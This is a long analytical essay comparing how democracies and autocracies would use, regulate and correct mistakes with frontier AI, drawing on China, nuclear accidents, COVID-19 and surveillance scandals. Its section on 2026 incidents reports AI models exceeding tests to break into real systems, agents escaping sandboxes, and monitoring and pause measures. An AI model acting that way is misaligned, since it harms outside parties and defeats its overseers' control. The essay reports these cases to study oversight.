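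A ruler could use AI to hold power permanently only if several things went right. His AI would have to keep doing what he wanted, which no developer can yet guarantee. Machines would have to replace soldiers, police, and the workers who run power stations and repair data centres, since any of them could refuse to cooperate. Engineers able to alter the model could betray him, as generals can now. Foreign governments would have to be unable or unwilling to intervene. None of this is clearly impossible, but permanent rule would depend on technology that doesn't exist yet, and the evidence from China shows only that AI makes repression cheaper and more effective.

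### Why autocracies differ

Some autocrats are more likely than others to gamble with a dangerous technology. Weeks found that civilian party regimes start conflicts about as rarely as democracies. This is because senior party members can remove a leader who starts a war and loses it. A personalist dictator controls appointments and the security services himself, so the people around him depend on him. Geddes, Wright and Frantz found that personalist regimes are more likely to end in violence, and a ruler who expects prison or death if he loses power has a reason to take large risks to keep it.

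China has moved towards personal rule. It abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and in October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. If Xi Jinping controlled frontier AI personally, he would need his colleagues even less, and China would become more like the regimes that take the greatest risks.

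Autocrats also tend to have poor information. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, and officials tell superiors what the superiors want to hear. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI could make this worse. A system that learns from censored speech and flattering reports will confirm what the leader already believes, and he will then make decisions that distort the next round of data. The Xinjiang platform had a similar weakness. The app scored officials on how well they carried out their tasks, and the campaign also targeted officials seen as disloyal, so officials had good reason to report suspects whether or not the suspects were dangerous.

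Bad information could lead an autocrat into a war he can't win. It is less of an obstacle to repressing his own citizens, because the police can use facial recognition to identify people in a crowd without knowing what the public thinks.

A ruling party also has reasons to be careful with AI. AI that escaped the party's control could end its monopoly on power, and AI that obeyed only the top leader would threaten everyone else in the leadership. Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing control gives it a common interest with the United States in preventing an AI disaster, but that fear does not protect Uyghurs, who are in danger from AI that works as the party intends.

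### China's positions and the talks of 2026

In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for human control of AI and an equal right for all countries to develop it. It also stresses national sovereignty and opposes technological barriers, a description that fits American chip controls. A month later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and that September its new national safety framework listed loss of human control as a risk of AI. These proposals address the dangers of AI, but their emphasis on sovereignty leaves each government free to decide how to use AI on its own people.

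China has made fewer commitments about military AI. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But China did not endorse the non-binding declarations that many other governments supported at military AI summits in 2024 and 2026. The United States did not endorse the 2026 declaration either.

Talks between the United States and China picked up in late 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). President Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its own account, said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine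 Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America pointed out in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks contained this promise. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but the White House put it in writing.

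Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and argues that they will go best if the United States has a large lead. The 2026 talks began when the American lead was only months, so a large lead is evidently not necessary for China to agree to talks. It might still help the United States get better terms.

### Would Chinese-held AI be worse than American-held AI?

Some people doubt it, and their best argument concerns foreign policy. China hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought several and has often tried to overthrow foreign governments. Someone in a third country might reasonably care more about this than about how either government treats its own citizens. However, China was much weaker than the United States for most of that time, which may partly explain its restraint. Its military pressure on Taiwan has grown with its power.

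Others expect China to share the wealth from AI more fairly than American companies would if AI replaces most paid work, because its ruling party calls itself socialist. But Xi has warned against "welfarism", which he thinks encourages laziness, and China spends a smaller share of its income on social benefits than most rich democracies do. Americans could vote for a government that taxed AI companies heavily and paid everyone an income, as long as their elections still worked.

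A more speculative argument is that a party with no fear of revolt might relax its control and tolerate criticism that could no longer threaten it. The surveillance in Inner Mongolia is evidence against this, since the party extended its tools to people it considered less of a threat. The freedom to criticise would also be worth much less if criticism could never change anything.

The strongest reason to prefer an American holder is that outsiders are more likely to discover and stop abuses. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that surveillance can also corrode democracies, but notes that independent courts, free media and civil society groups there help expose and check it. China has no independent courts or free press. The world learned about the camps in Xinjiang from satellite images, leaked documents, purchasing records and people who had left the country, and by then the police had detained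 hundreds of thousands of people.

Because the United States and China both have capable firms, nobody gets to choose between American and Chinese AI. American policy mostly affects how many months or years pass before China can do what the United States can. That delay could matter a great deal for cyberattacks and new weapons. It would help Uyghurs less, because the police interned them using cameras, simple rules and a huge number of officials, all of which China already has.

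## Which governments are better at noticing and fixing mistakes with dangerous technology?

A government can do great harm with frontier AI by accident as well as through deliberate abuse, which outsiders can expose more easily in a democracy. Advocates of democratic control expect open societies to catch mistakes sooner too. Defenders of centralised government reply that noticing a mistake is little use unless somebody can act on it quickly.

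The philosopher Karl Popper made the case for openness in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought political theorists should focus less on who should rule and more on how to stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. Every policy has unforeseen effects, he argued, so people need to be free to point them out and to replace leaders who won't listen.

The best-known evidence comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no independent democracy with a fairly free press had ever had a major famine. By his figure, China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed close to 30 million people. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests so much that the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. India has had no comparable famine since independence in 1947. But Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in *Hunger and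 Public Action* (1989) that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine caused in total. Newspapers and opposition parties responded well to sudden starvation but badly to permanent undernourishment, which was not considered newsworthy.

The case for centralised government is that it can act quickly, because its ruling party doesn't have to win a vote or a lawsuit before closing a factory. Deng Xiaoping, then China's leader, said in 1987 that the great advantage of the socialist system was that the leadership could carry out a decision at once, without interference.

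### How the delays add up

Suppose a technology starts to cause harm, which doubles every three months until the government has noticed it, decided what to do and acted. Suppose also that an open system takes 2 months to notice, because reporters and opposition politicians look for problems, then 10 months to decide and 2 to act. A closed system takes 10 months to notice, because officials hide bad news, then 1 month to decide and 1 to act. The open system takes 14 months in total and the closed one 12, so the harm ends up about 59 percent greater under the open system.

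These numbers are invented, and modest changes can reverse the result:

| Case | Open system (notice + decide + act) | Closed system (notice + decide + act) | First to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 2 + 10 + 2 = 14 | 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 | Closed, by 2 months |
| Officials can't hide the danger | 2 + 10 + 2 = 14 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | Closed, by 9 months |
| Officials hide it for two years | 2 + 10 + 2 = 14 | 24 + 1 + 1 = 26 | Open, by 12 months |
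| Most voters agree on the remedy | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 | 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 | Open, by 5 months |
| The open system has agreed an emergency rule beforehand | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 | Open, by 7 months |

The open system fixes a mistake first if the time it gains by noticing sooner is greater than the extra time it takes to decide and act. With the original numbers, it notices 8 months sooner but takes 10 months longer to respond, so it fixes the mistake 2 months later.

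Now suppose the harm becomes irreversible at month 6. With the original numbers, both systems act too late. The open society learns of the danger at month 2 but is still arguing at month 6, and the closed one doesn't find out until month 10. The open society can meet the deadline if it has already agreed who may act and when, although emergency powers carry their own dangers. The closed one can meet it only if bad news reaches its leaders much faster than usual.

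### Two nuclear accidents

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor core melted. The operators warned state officials about three hours later, and the Associated Press reported the emergency around nine. The company played down the accident at first, but reporters kept asking questions. Within two weeks President Carter appointed a commission, which published its findings in October. By December the industry had set up a new body to inspect its plants.

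The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The authorities began to evacuate Pripyat, the nearest town, about 36 hours later. They made no national announcement until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout, and Mikhail Gorbachev didn't address the country until 14 May. Meanwhile, many children went on drinking contaminated milk. United Nations scientists counted more than 6,000 thyroid cancers by 2005 among people exposed as children or teenagers, and linked a large share of them to radioactive iodine, much of it from milk. Once the leadership had decided to act, it moved about 116,000 people that year and enclosed the ruined reactor by November.

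The American reactor released far less radiation, largely because it had a strong containment building, so the death tolls are a poor test of the two governments. Speed of disclosure is a better test, and the United States disclosed its accident far faster.

The United States did less well before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident than after it. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and an engineer at the manufacturer had warned that this could cause a serious accident elsewhere, but the company didn't pass the warning on to its customers. Soviet designers knew by 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the power of a Chernobyl-type reactor, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't. Democracies can also hide nuclear accidents when weapons are involved. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full report on a 1957 fire at Windscale,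 a reactor that made plutonium for bombs, and the government kept it secret for 30 years.

### COVID-19

Doctors in Wuhan noticed the new virus quickly. One reported unusual pneumonia cases to local health officials on 27 December 2019, and three days later another, Li Wenliang, warned colleagues in a private chat. The police reprimanded Li on 3 January. The Associated Press later found from internal documents that national health officials had discussed the danger in a confidential teleconference on 14 January. The government did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, and it locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million, three days later. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* (2020) that the same measures one week earlier would have cut China's cases by 66 percent by the end of February, and three weeks earlier by 95 percent.

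Some democracies had warning but acted late. Britain ordered its first lockdown on 23 March, two months after Wuhan's. Other democracies had prepared. Taiwan, which had dealt with SARS in 2003, began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December. South Korea had changed its law after a MERS outbreak in 2015 to let regulators approve tests quickly in an emergency, and they approved the first COVID-19 test on 4 February. Democracies can therefore make decisions quickly, although Taiwan and South Korea had both learned from an earlier disaster.

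China's later record shows another weakness of fast decisions. Its strict controls kept deaths very low for almost three years, but the government was slow to plan how to end them. When it dropped the controls in December 2022, only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster vaccine. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated in *JAMA Network Open* that 1.87 million more people than usual died over the next two months. The government reported about 60,000 hospital deaths for the first five weeks.

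### Asbestos and leaded petrol

Openness is least useful when a harm appears decades after its cause. A British factory inspector described the damage done by asbestos dust in 1898. Britain limited the dust in factories in 1931 and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. American regulators tried to ban most uses in 1989, but a court threw out most of the ban two years later. They didn't ban the only type still in use until 2024. Manufacturers had hidden evidence for much of that time, and the free press didn't find it. Autocracies did no better, since Russia still mines more asbestos than any other country.

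Leaded petrol closely fits the delay example. Public health experts warned about it in 1925. The US government ordered the first cuts in 1973 and ended sales for road vehicles 23 years later, in 1996. China's government ordered a switch to unleaded petrol in 1998 and completed it in 2000. China's phase-out was about ten times as fast but finished four years after the US one, and China could rely on medical research and refining methods that other countries had already developed.

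### Comparisons across many countries

Single cases are easy to cherry-pick. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), Matthew Kahn compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 and found fewer deaths from natural disasters in democracies. But in *"Gimme Shelter"* (2017), Anna Persson and Marina Povitkina found that democracy seemed to protect people only where the state was competent and fairly honest.

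Evidence from the pandemic is more mixed. Vageesh Jain, Jonathan Clarke and Thomas Beaney (2022) found that more democratic countries had lower excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times). But a study of 177 countries and territories by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, found no clear link between democracy and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people predicted infections better.

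All such studies depend on honest figures. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, against the 5.4 million that governments had attributed to COVID-19. Some of the gap reflects poor record-keeping rather than lying, and countries that keep the worst records are hard to include in any study.

In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez tests whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth by comparing official GDP figures with satellite records of light at night. Places generally give off more light as their economies grow, and satellites record it regardless of what governments report. His data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, with Freedom House ratings as the measure of how authoritarian each one was. The same increase in light went with a larger reported increase in GDP in autocracies than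 in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 percent, so that real growth of 7.4 percent would be reported as 10 percent.

The gap was largest in investment and government spending, which officials can most easily inflate. It also grew once countries became too rich for a kind of aid reserved for poor ones, and so had less reason to look poor. Both patterns suggest that autocracies inflate their figures, rather than that their economies need less light. If autocracies also undercount deaths, official figures make them look safer than they are. The same doubt will apply to any count of AI accidents.

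### The speed of AI regulation

China was by far the fastest to regulate generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and China's regulator published draft rules the following April. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data were true. After companies and academics objected, the regulator asked companies only to take steps to improve accuracy, so Chinese officials respond to some kinds of criticism.

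| Jurisdiction | Binding rule | Start | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Interim measures for public generative AI services | August 2023 | 8 |
| European Union | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 32 |
| California | Safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers | January 2026 | 37 |
| European Union | Power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models | August 2026 | 44 |
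| United States (federal) | No general law on frontier models | n/a | n/a |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the original text contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them while the technology was changing. The law also affects American companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets out how the company handles models that the Act covers.

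Congress has been slower still. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to undergo outside audits and report incidents. Federal action could also remove existing rules. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

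A government that acts fast fixes the problems its leaders care about. China regulated AI sooner than California and the European Union did, but its first rules dealt mainly with political content, and its 2025 safety framework is only guidance. California and the European Union took longer and wrote binding rules on catastrophic risks.

### Noticing accidents at AI companies

The accidents of 2026 are a more direct test of whether openness leads to correction. In one case, a democratic government reported its own mistake in August. Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access during hacking tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber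 tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because someone had set up a test environment wrongly. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic noticed it only in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

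Public criticism also changed how Anthropic described these cases. The company had told Congress in a letter that they were best understood as the result of the faulty setup, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later retreated from that position. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

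### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports and lets METR criticise them. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk, even allowing for the revisions METR expected. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its chemical and biological safeguards for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that month's report.

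In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. This is good evidence that a company in an open society may tolerate embarrassing criticism, but not yet that it will change its methods in response.

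Anthropic was less open about how far AI is speeding up its own research. In August it told the public that the speed-up was not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. Readers can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial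 position.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors governments place in banks. Gyges objects that METR has close social ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Bank supervisors have legal authority, so the comparison does make the current arrangement look stronger than it is.

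### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped work three times in 2026 after something went wrong. In July, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended access to an internal model built for long tasks because staff had seen failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

The second pause came after agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI also tightened the isolation of its research systems and widened its monitoring, which uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as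 the model use it checks. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

About a month later, an agent in training got around the internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It has since removed live internet access from frontier training, and a central system can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

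These responses took hours or weeks, far less than the 12 months that the open system in the example takes to decide and act. OpenAI could move quickly because it didn't need anyone's agreement, which also meant that it alone chose when each pause ended. The September failure suggests that the August repairs were incomplete, so disclosing a mistake and stopping work didn't guarantee a fix.

Internal critics may also find it harder to speak up. At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety staff, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking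 out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but they know about the dispute because all three could publish their side.

Chinese companies have disclosed much less. They may have had fewer accidents, since their models are less capable, but Martínez's findings are a reason not to assume that no accidents happened just because none were reported. Democracy makes disclosure safer and concealment harder, but it doesn't guarantee disclosure, as the poor records of xAI and Mistral show.

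### Errors that nobody can correct in time

Openness helps with errors that are visible, slow to develop and reversible. AI may produce errors that are none of these. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic also assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones. If a thief copied a model's weights, for example, the company could find the security hole, publish an honest account and repair its systems, but it couldn't get the copies back.

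For dangers like that, a democracy needs to decide in advance who can stop a training run and on what evidence, much as South Korea decided how to approve tests before it needed them. OpenAI has begun to do this for itself, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Congress has not yet given a public body the power to enforce such a rule.

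## What do surveillance abuses and secret programmes in democracies show?

Democratic governments also do harm on purpose, and some have secretly spied on their own citizens for decades. This history can be read as evidence that democracies would use frontier AI much as autocracies would, or that democracies discover and reform such programmes, which autocracies rarely do. To judge between these readings, it helps to know who approved each programme, who it was hidden from and what changed afterwards.

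### COINTELPRO, SHAMROCK and MINARET

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a set of covert operations to disrupt political groups inside the United States. Its targets included communists, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalists and the student left. *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*, the 1976 report of a Senate committee led by Frank Church, says the FBI turned to covert operations partly out of frustration with Supreme Court rulings that limited what the government could do openly against dissidents. Its agents tried to break up marriages, get people sacked and encourage gang warfare between violent groups. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as a call to kill himself.

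The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, approved the COINTELPRO operations, and few people outside the bureau knew what they involved. They became public because burglars stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and posted them to newspapers. Hoover ended the programme the next month. Congress didn't investigate properly until 1975, after The New York Times had reported that the CIA was also spying on Americans. The investigating committee found that COINTELPRO had been more extensive than the stolen files suggested, according to HeinOnline (2026).

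The committee also uncovered two programmes at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams from August 1945 to May 1975, as the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* explains. The companies worried that this was illegal, so in 1947 the defence secretary assured them that the government wouldn't prosecute. In MINARET, the NSA searched intercepted messages for the names on a watch list, which included Americans from the early 1960s until 1973. *National Security Agency Tracking of U.S. Citizens* (Burr, 2017) lists the actor Donald Sutherland and the group Vietnam Veterans Against the War among those on it.

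Investigators found SHAMROCK partly by luck. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider recalls that he was 30 when the committee assigned him and one colleague to investigate the NSA. An early lead was a passing reference in CIA material to a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams.

Congress had paid for the NSA since 1952 while knowing little about what it did. It had known even less about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War at a cost of about $2 billion. By mid-1944 the government had briefed only seven congressional leaders on the project, while Soviet spies inside it were already sending its secrets to Moscow. A democracy can therefore develop a decisive technology without most of its elected representatives knowing it exists.

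The investigations led to reforms. In 1976 the attorney general, Edward Levi, issued guidelines that restricted FBI investigations of political groups, and both houses of Congress soon set up permanent intelligence committees. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a special court. To spy on someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government generally had to show this court probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. But hardly anyone went to prison. A jury convicted two senior FBI officials in 1980 of authorising illegal break-ins, and President Reagan pardoned them the next year.

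### Bulk telephone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The NSA did this without the special court's approval until 2006, when the court began to order phone companies to hand the records over. Both the court's orders and its interpretation of the law were secret.

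Some members of Congress knew about the programme but couldn't discuss it in public. In March 2013 one of them, Senator Ron Wyden, asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at an open hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists one of the court's orders. USA Today had reported on the collection in 2006, but officials had refused to confirm it, so challengers had struggled to prove it in court.

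In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The USA FREEDOM Act ended the programme that year. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request specific ones. A government privacy board had already found no case in which the bulk records made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The United States charged Snowden with espionage but never charged Clapper.

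### Searches of Section 702 data

Congress made another part of Bush's secret surveillance legal in 2008 through Section 702 of the surveillance act. It lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a court order for each target, provided the foreigners are abroad. The agencies had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The messages they collect include those between targets and Americans, and the FBI can search these by an American's name or email address without a warrant.

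The FBI broke the rules for these searches on a large scale. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that Justice Department reviewers noticed a sharp rise in improper searches from about 2016. Many came from "batch jobs", in which an agent searches many names at once, so a single mistake can produce thousands of violations. The special court ruled in 2018 that the FBI's practices violated the Constitution, and the public learned of the ruling a year later. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), agents improperly searched for protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

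The FBI tightened its procedures in 2021 and 2022, and Congress wrote many of the changes into law in 2024. The number of searches for Americans fell sharply, according to the government's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026):

| Year | Searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The government also reports that 98.9 percent of the searches it reviewed followed the rules. The inspector general confirmed that widespread abuse appeared to have stopped, but had only a year of evidence and found that the FBI's own audit office was short of staff.

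The last two counts are incomplete. In August 2024 Justice Department overseers discovered that FBI staff were using a filtering tool to search the data without recording, justifying or getting approval for the searches. The department shut the tool down in early 2025. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, cites press reports that a court criticised similar tools at the FBI, NSA and CIA in a March 2026 opinion. The recorded drop since 2022 is so large that the improvement is probably real, but nobody outside the government can tell its actual size.

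That opinion is still secret. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), the 2024 law gave officials 180 days to review important opinions for release. By that standard, the review was due in mid-September.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress didn't renew it, but the court had approved another year of collection in March. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that such approvals remain valid until they run out, which for this one is 17 March 2027. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets. Wyden and others want a warrant requirement first. In late November Congress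 still hadn't decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. The expiry date forced a public argument, but the agencies could continue collection for nine months after the law expired.

### Spyware in Poland, Spain and Greece

Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. It can then read messages and switch on the microphone. NSO says it sells only to governments.

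Poland's anti-corruption agency bought the Pegasus spyware in 2017 with money from a fund meant for victims of crime. The agency needed judges' approval to use it, but judges later said they hadn't known what kind of tool they were approving. In December 2021, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, revealed that someone had hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, while he was running the opposition's election campaign. The governing party lost power in 2023, and the new government disclosed that the state had used Pegasus against 578 people. Parliament opened an inquiry in 2024 but had not passed a full reform of the surveillance laws by the end of 2025.

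Citizen Lab reported in April 2022 that at least 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement had been targeted with spyware, mostly between 2017 and 2020. The Spanish government admitted to spying on 18 of them with a judge's approval and dismissed its intelligence chief. It promised to replace the official secrets law, which dates from Franco's dictatorship, but didn't send parliament a bill until 2025.

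The Greek scandal involved both ordinary phone tapping and a different spyware product, Predator. The intelligence service tapped the journalist Thanasis Koukakis in 2020. After he asked the privacy regulator whether his phone was being tapped, parliament took away the regulator's power to tell people about national security taps. In 2022 the European Parliament's technicians found that someone had tried to infect the phone of Nikos Androulakis, an opposition leader, with Predator. The intelligence service had also tapped him. The intelligence chief and the prime minister's top aide resigned, though the government denies using Predator. A law passed that December banned private trade in spyware but allowed the state to buy it.

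### How long exposure and reform took

In the table below, a case counts as exposed once the public had solid proof of its scale, and as reformed once a new law or binding guidelines restricted it.

| Case | Start | Exposure | Reform | Years hidden | Years from exposure to reform | Who uncovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | 1975 | 1978 | 30 | 3 | Senate investigators and the press |
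| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | 1976 | 15 | 5 | Burglars |
| MINARET | About 1962 | 1975 | 1978 | 13 | 3 | Senate investigators and the press |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | 2013 | 2015 | 12 | 2 | A contractor |
| Section 702 searches | About 2016 | 2019 | 2024 | 3 | 5 | Justice Department reviewers and a court |
| Pegasus in Poland | 2017 | 2021 | None by end of 2025 | 4 | More than 4 | Outside researchers |
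| Pegasus in Spain | 2017 | 2022 | None by end of 2025 | 5 | More than 3 | Outside researchers |
| Spyware in Greece | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 | 2 | Under 1 | Journalists, researchers and the European Parliament |

The median programme stayed hidden for eight and a half years. Reform took another three to four years, depending on how long Poland and Spain take to reform. In the six cases with a reform, the median time from start to reform was 15 years. Eight cases are too few for precise estimates, and some of the dates are debatable. For example, the FBI began to fix its Section 702 searches before Congress acted in 2024. But even using dates that shorten the delays, most lasted years.

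Official bodies played a leading part in uncovering only three of the eight cases. Exposure of the other five depended on outsiders, and in two cases on people who broke the law. Democracies were much better at responding to evidence than at finding it.

### AI surveillance in democracies

Most of these programmes relied on people to read what machines collected, and AI can now do much of that reading. Many democracies already use AI for surveillance. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), by the political scientist Steven Feldstein, found that at least 75 of 176 countries did so, including 51 percent of liberal democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. His 2022 update counted 97 of 179 countries. Feldstein recorded whether governments used tools such as facial recognition, not whether they abused them, and rich countries can afford more of these tools. His figures are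 therefore weak evidence of how repressive a government is.

Autocracies are more likely than democracies to buy spyware. Feldstein and Brian Kot found in 2023 that 44 autocracies and 30 democracies had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from phones since 2011. That is about half of autocracies and a third of democracies by V-Dem's current totals.

In the United States, federal agencies have recently pooled much more data about residents. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) receives tax, Medicaid and airline passenger data from other agencies, and the border agency has bought data from the online advertising industry, according to Nazzaro, in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*. The Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 list of its AI systems includes one that ICE uses to summarise tips from the public with language models. It also includes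 Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE agents use to photograph people's faces and check them against government records. According to an internal document reported by 404 Media in 2025, people could not refuse a scan, and the government would keep the photos for 15 years, even those of citizens.

The public evidence that agencies are combining data is stronger than the evidence that they are analysing all of it with frontier AI. But once the data are in one place, a capable model could build detailed profiles of millions of people without agencies collecting anything new. That possibility was part of Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans.

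### How different are democracies from autocracies?

The Church Committee's findings support the sceptical reading. In a passage that Alpha History reproduces, the committee accused parts of the government of "tactics unworthy of a democracy" that sometimes resembled those of totalitarian regimes. It also concluded unanimously that the problems were not the work of "any single administration, party, or man". SHAMROCK lasted through five presidencies and into a sixth, so the programme continued even though voters changed the government several times.

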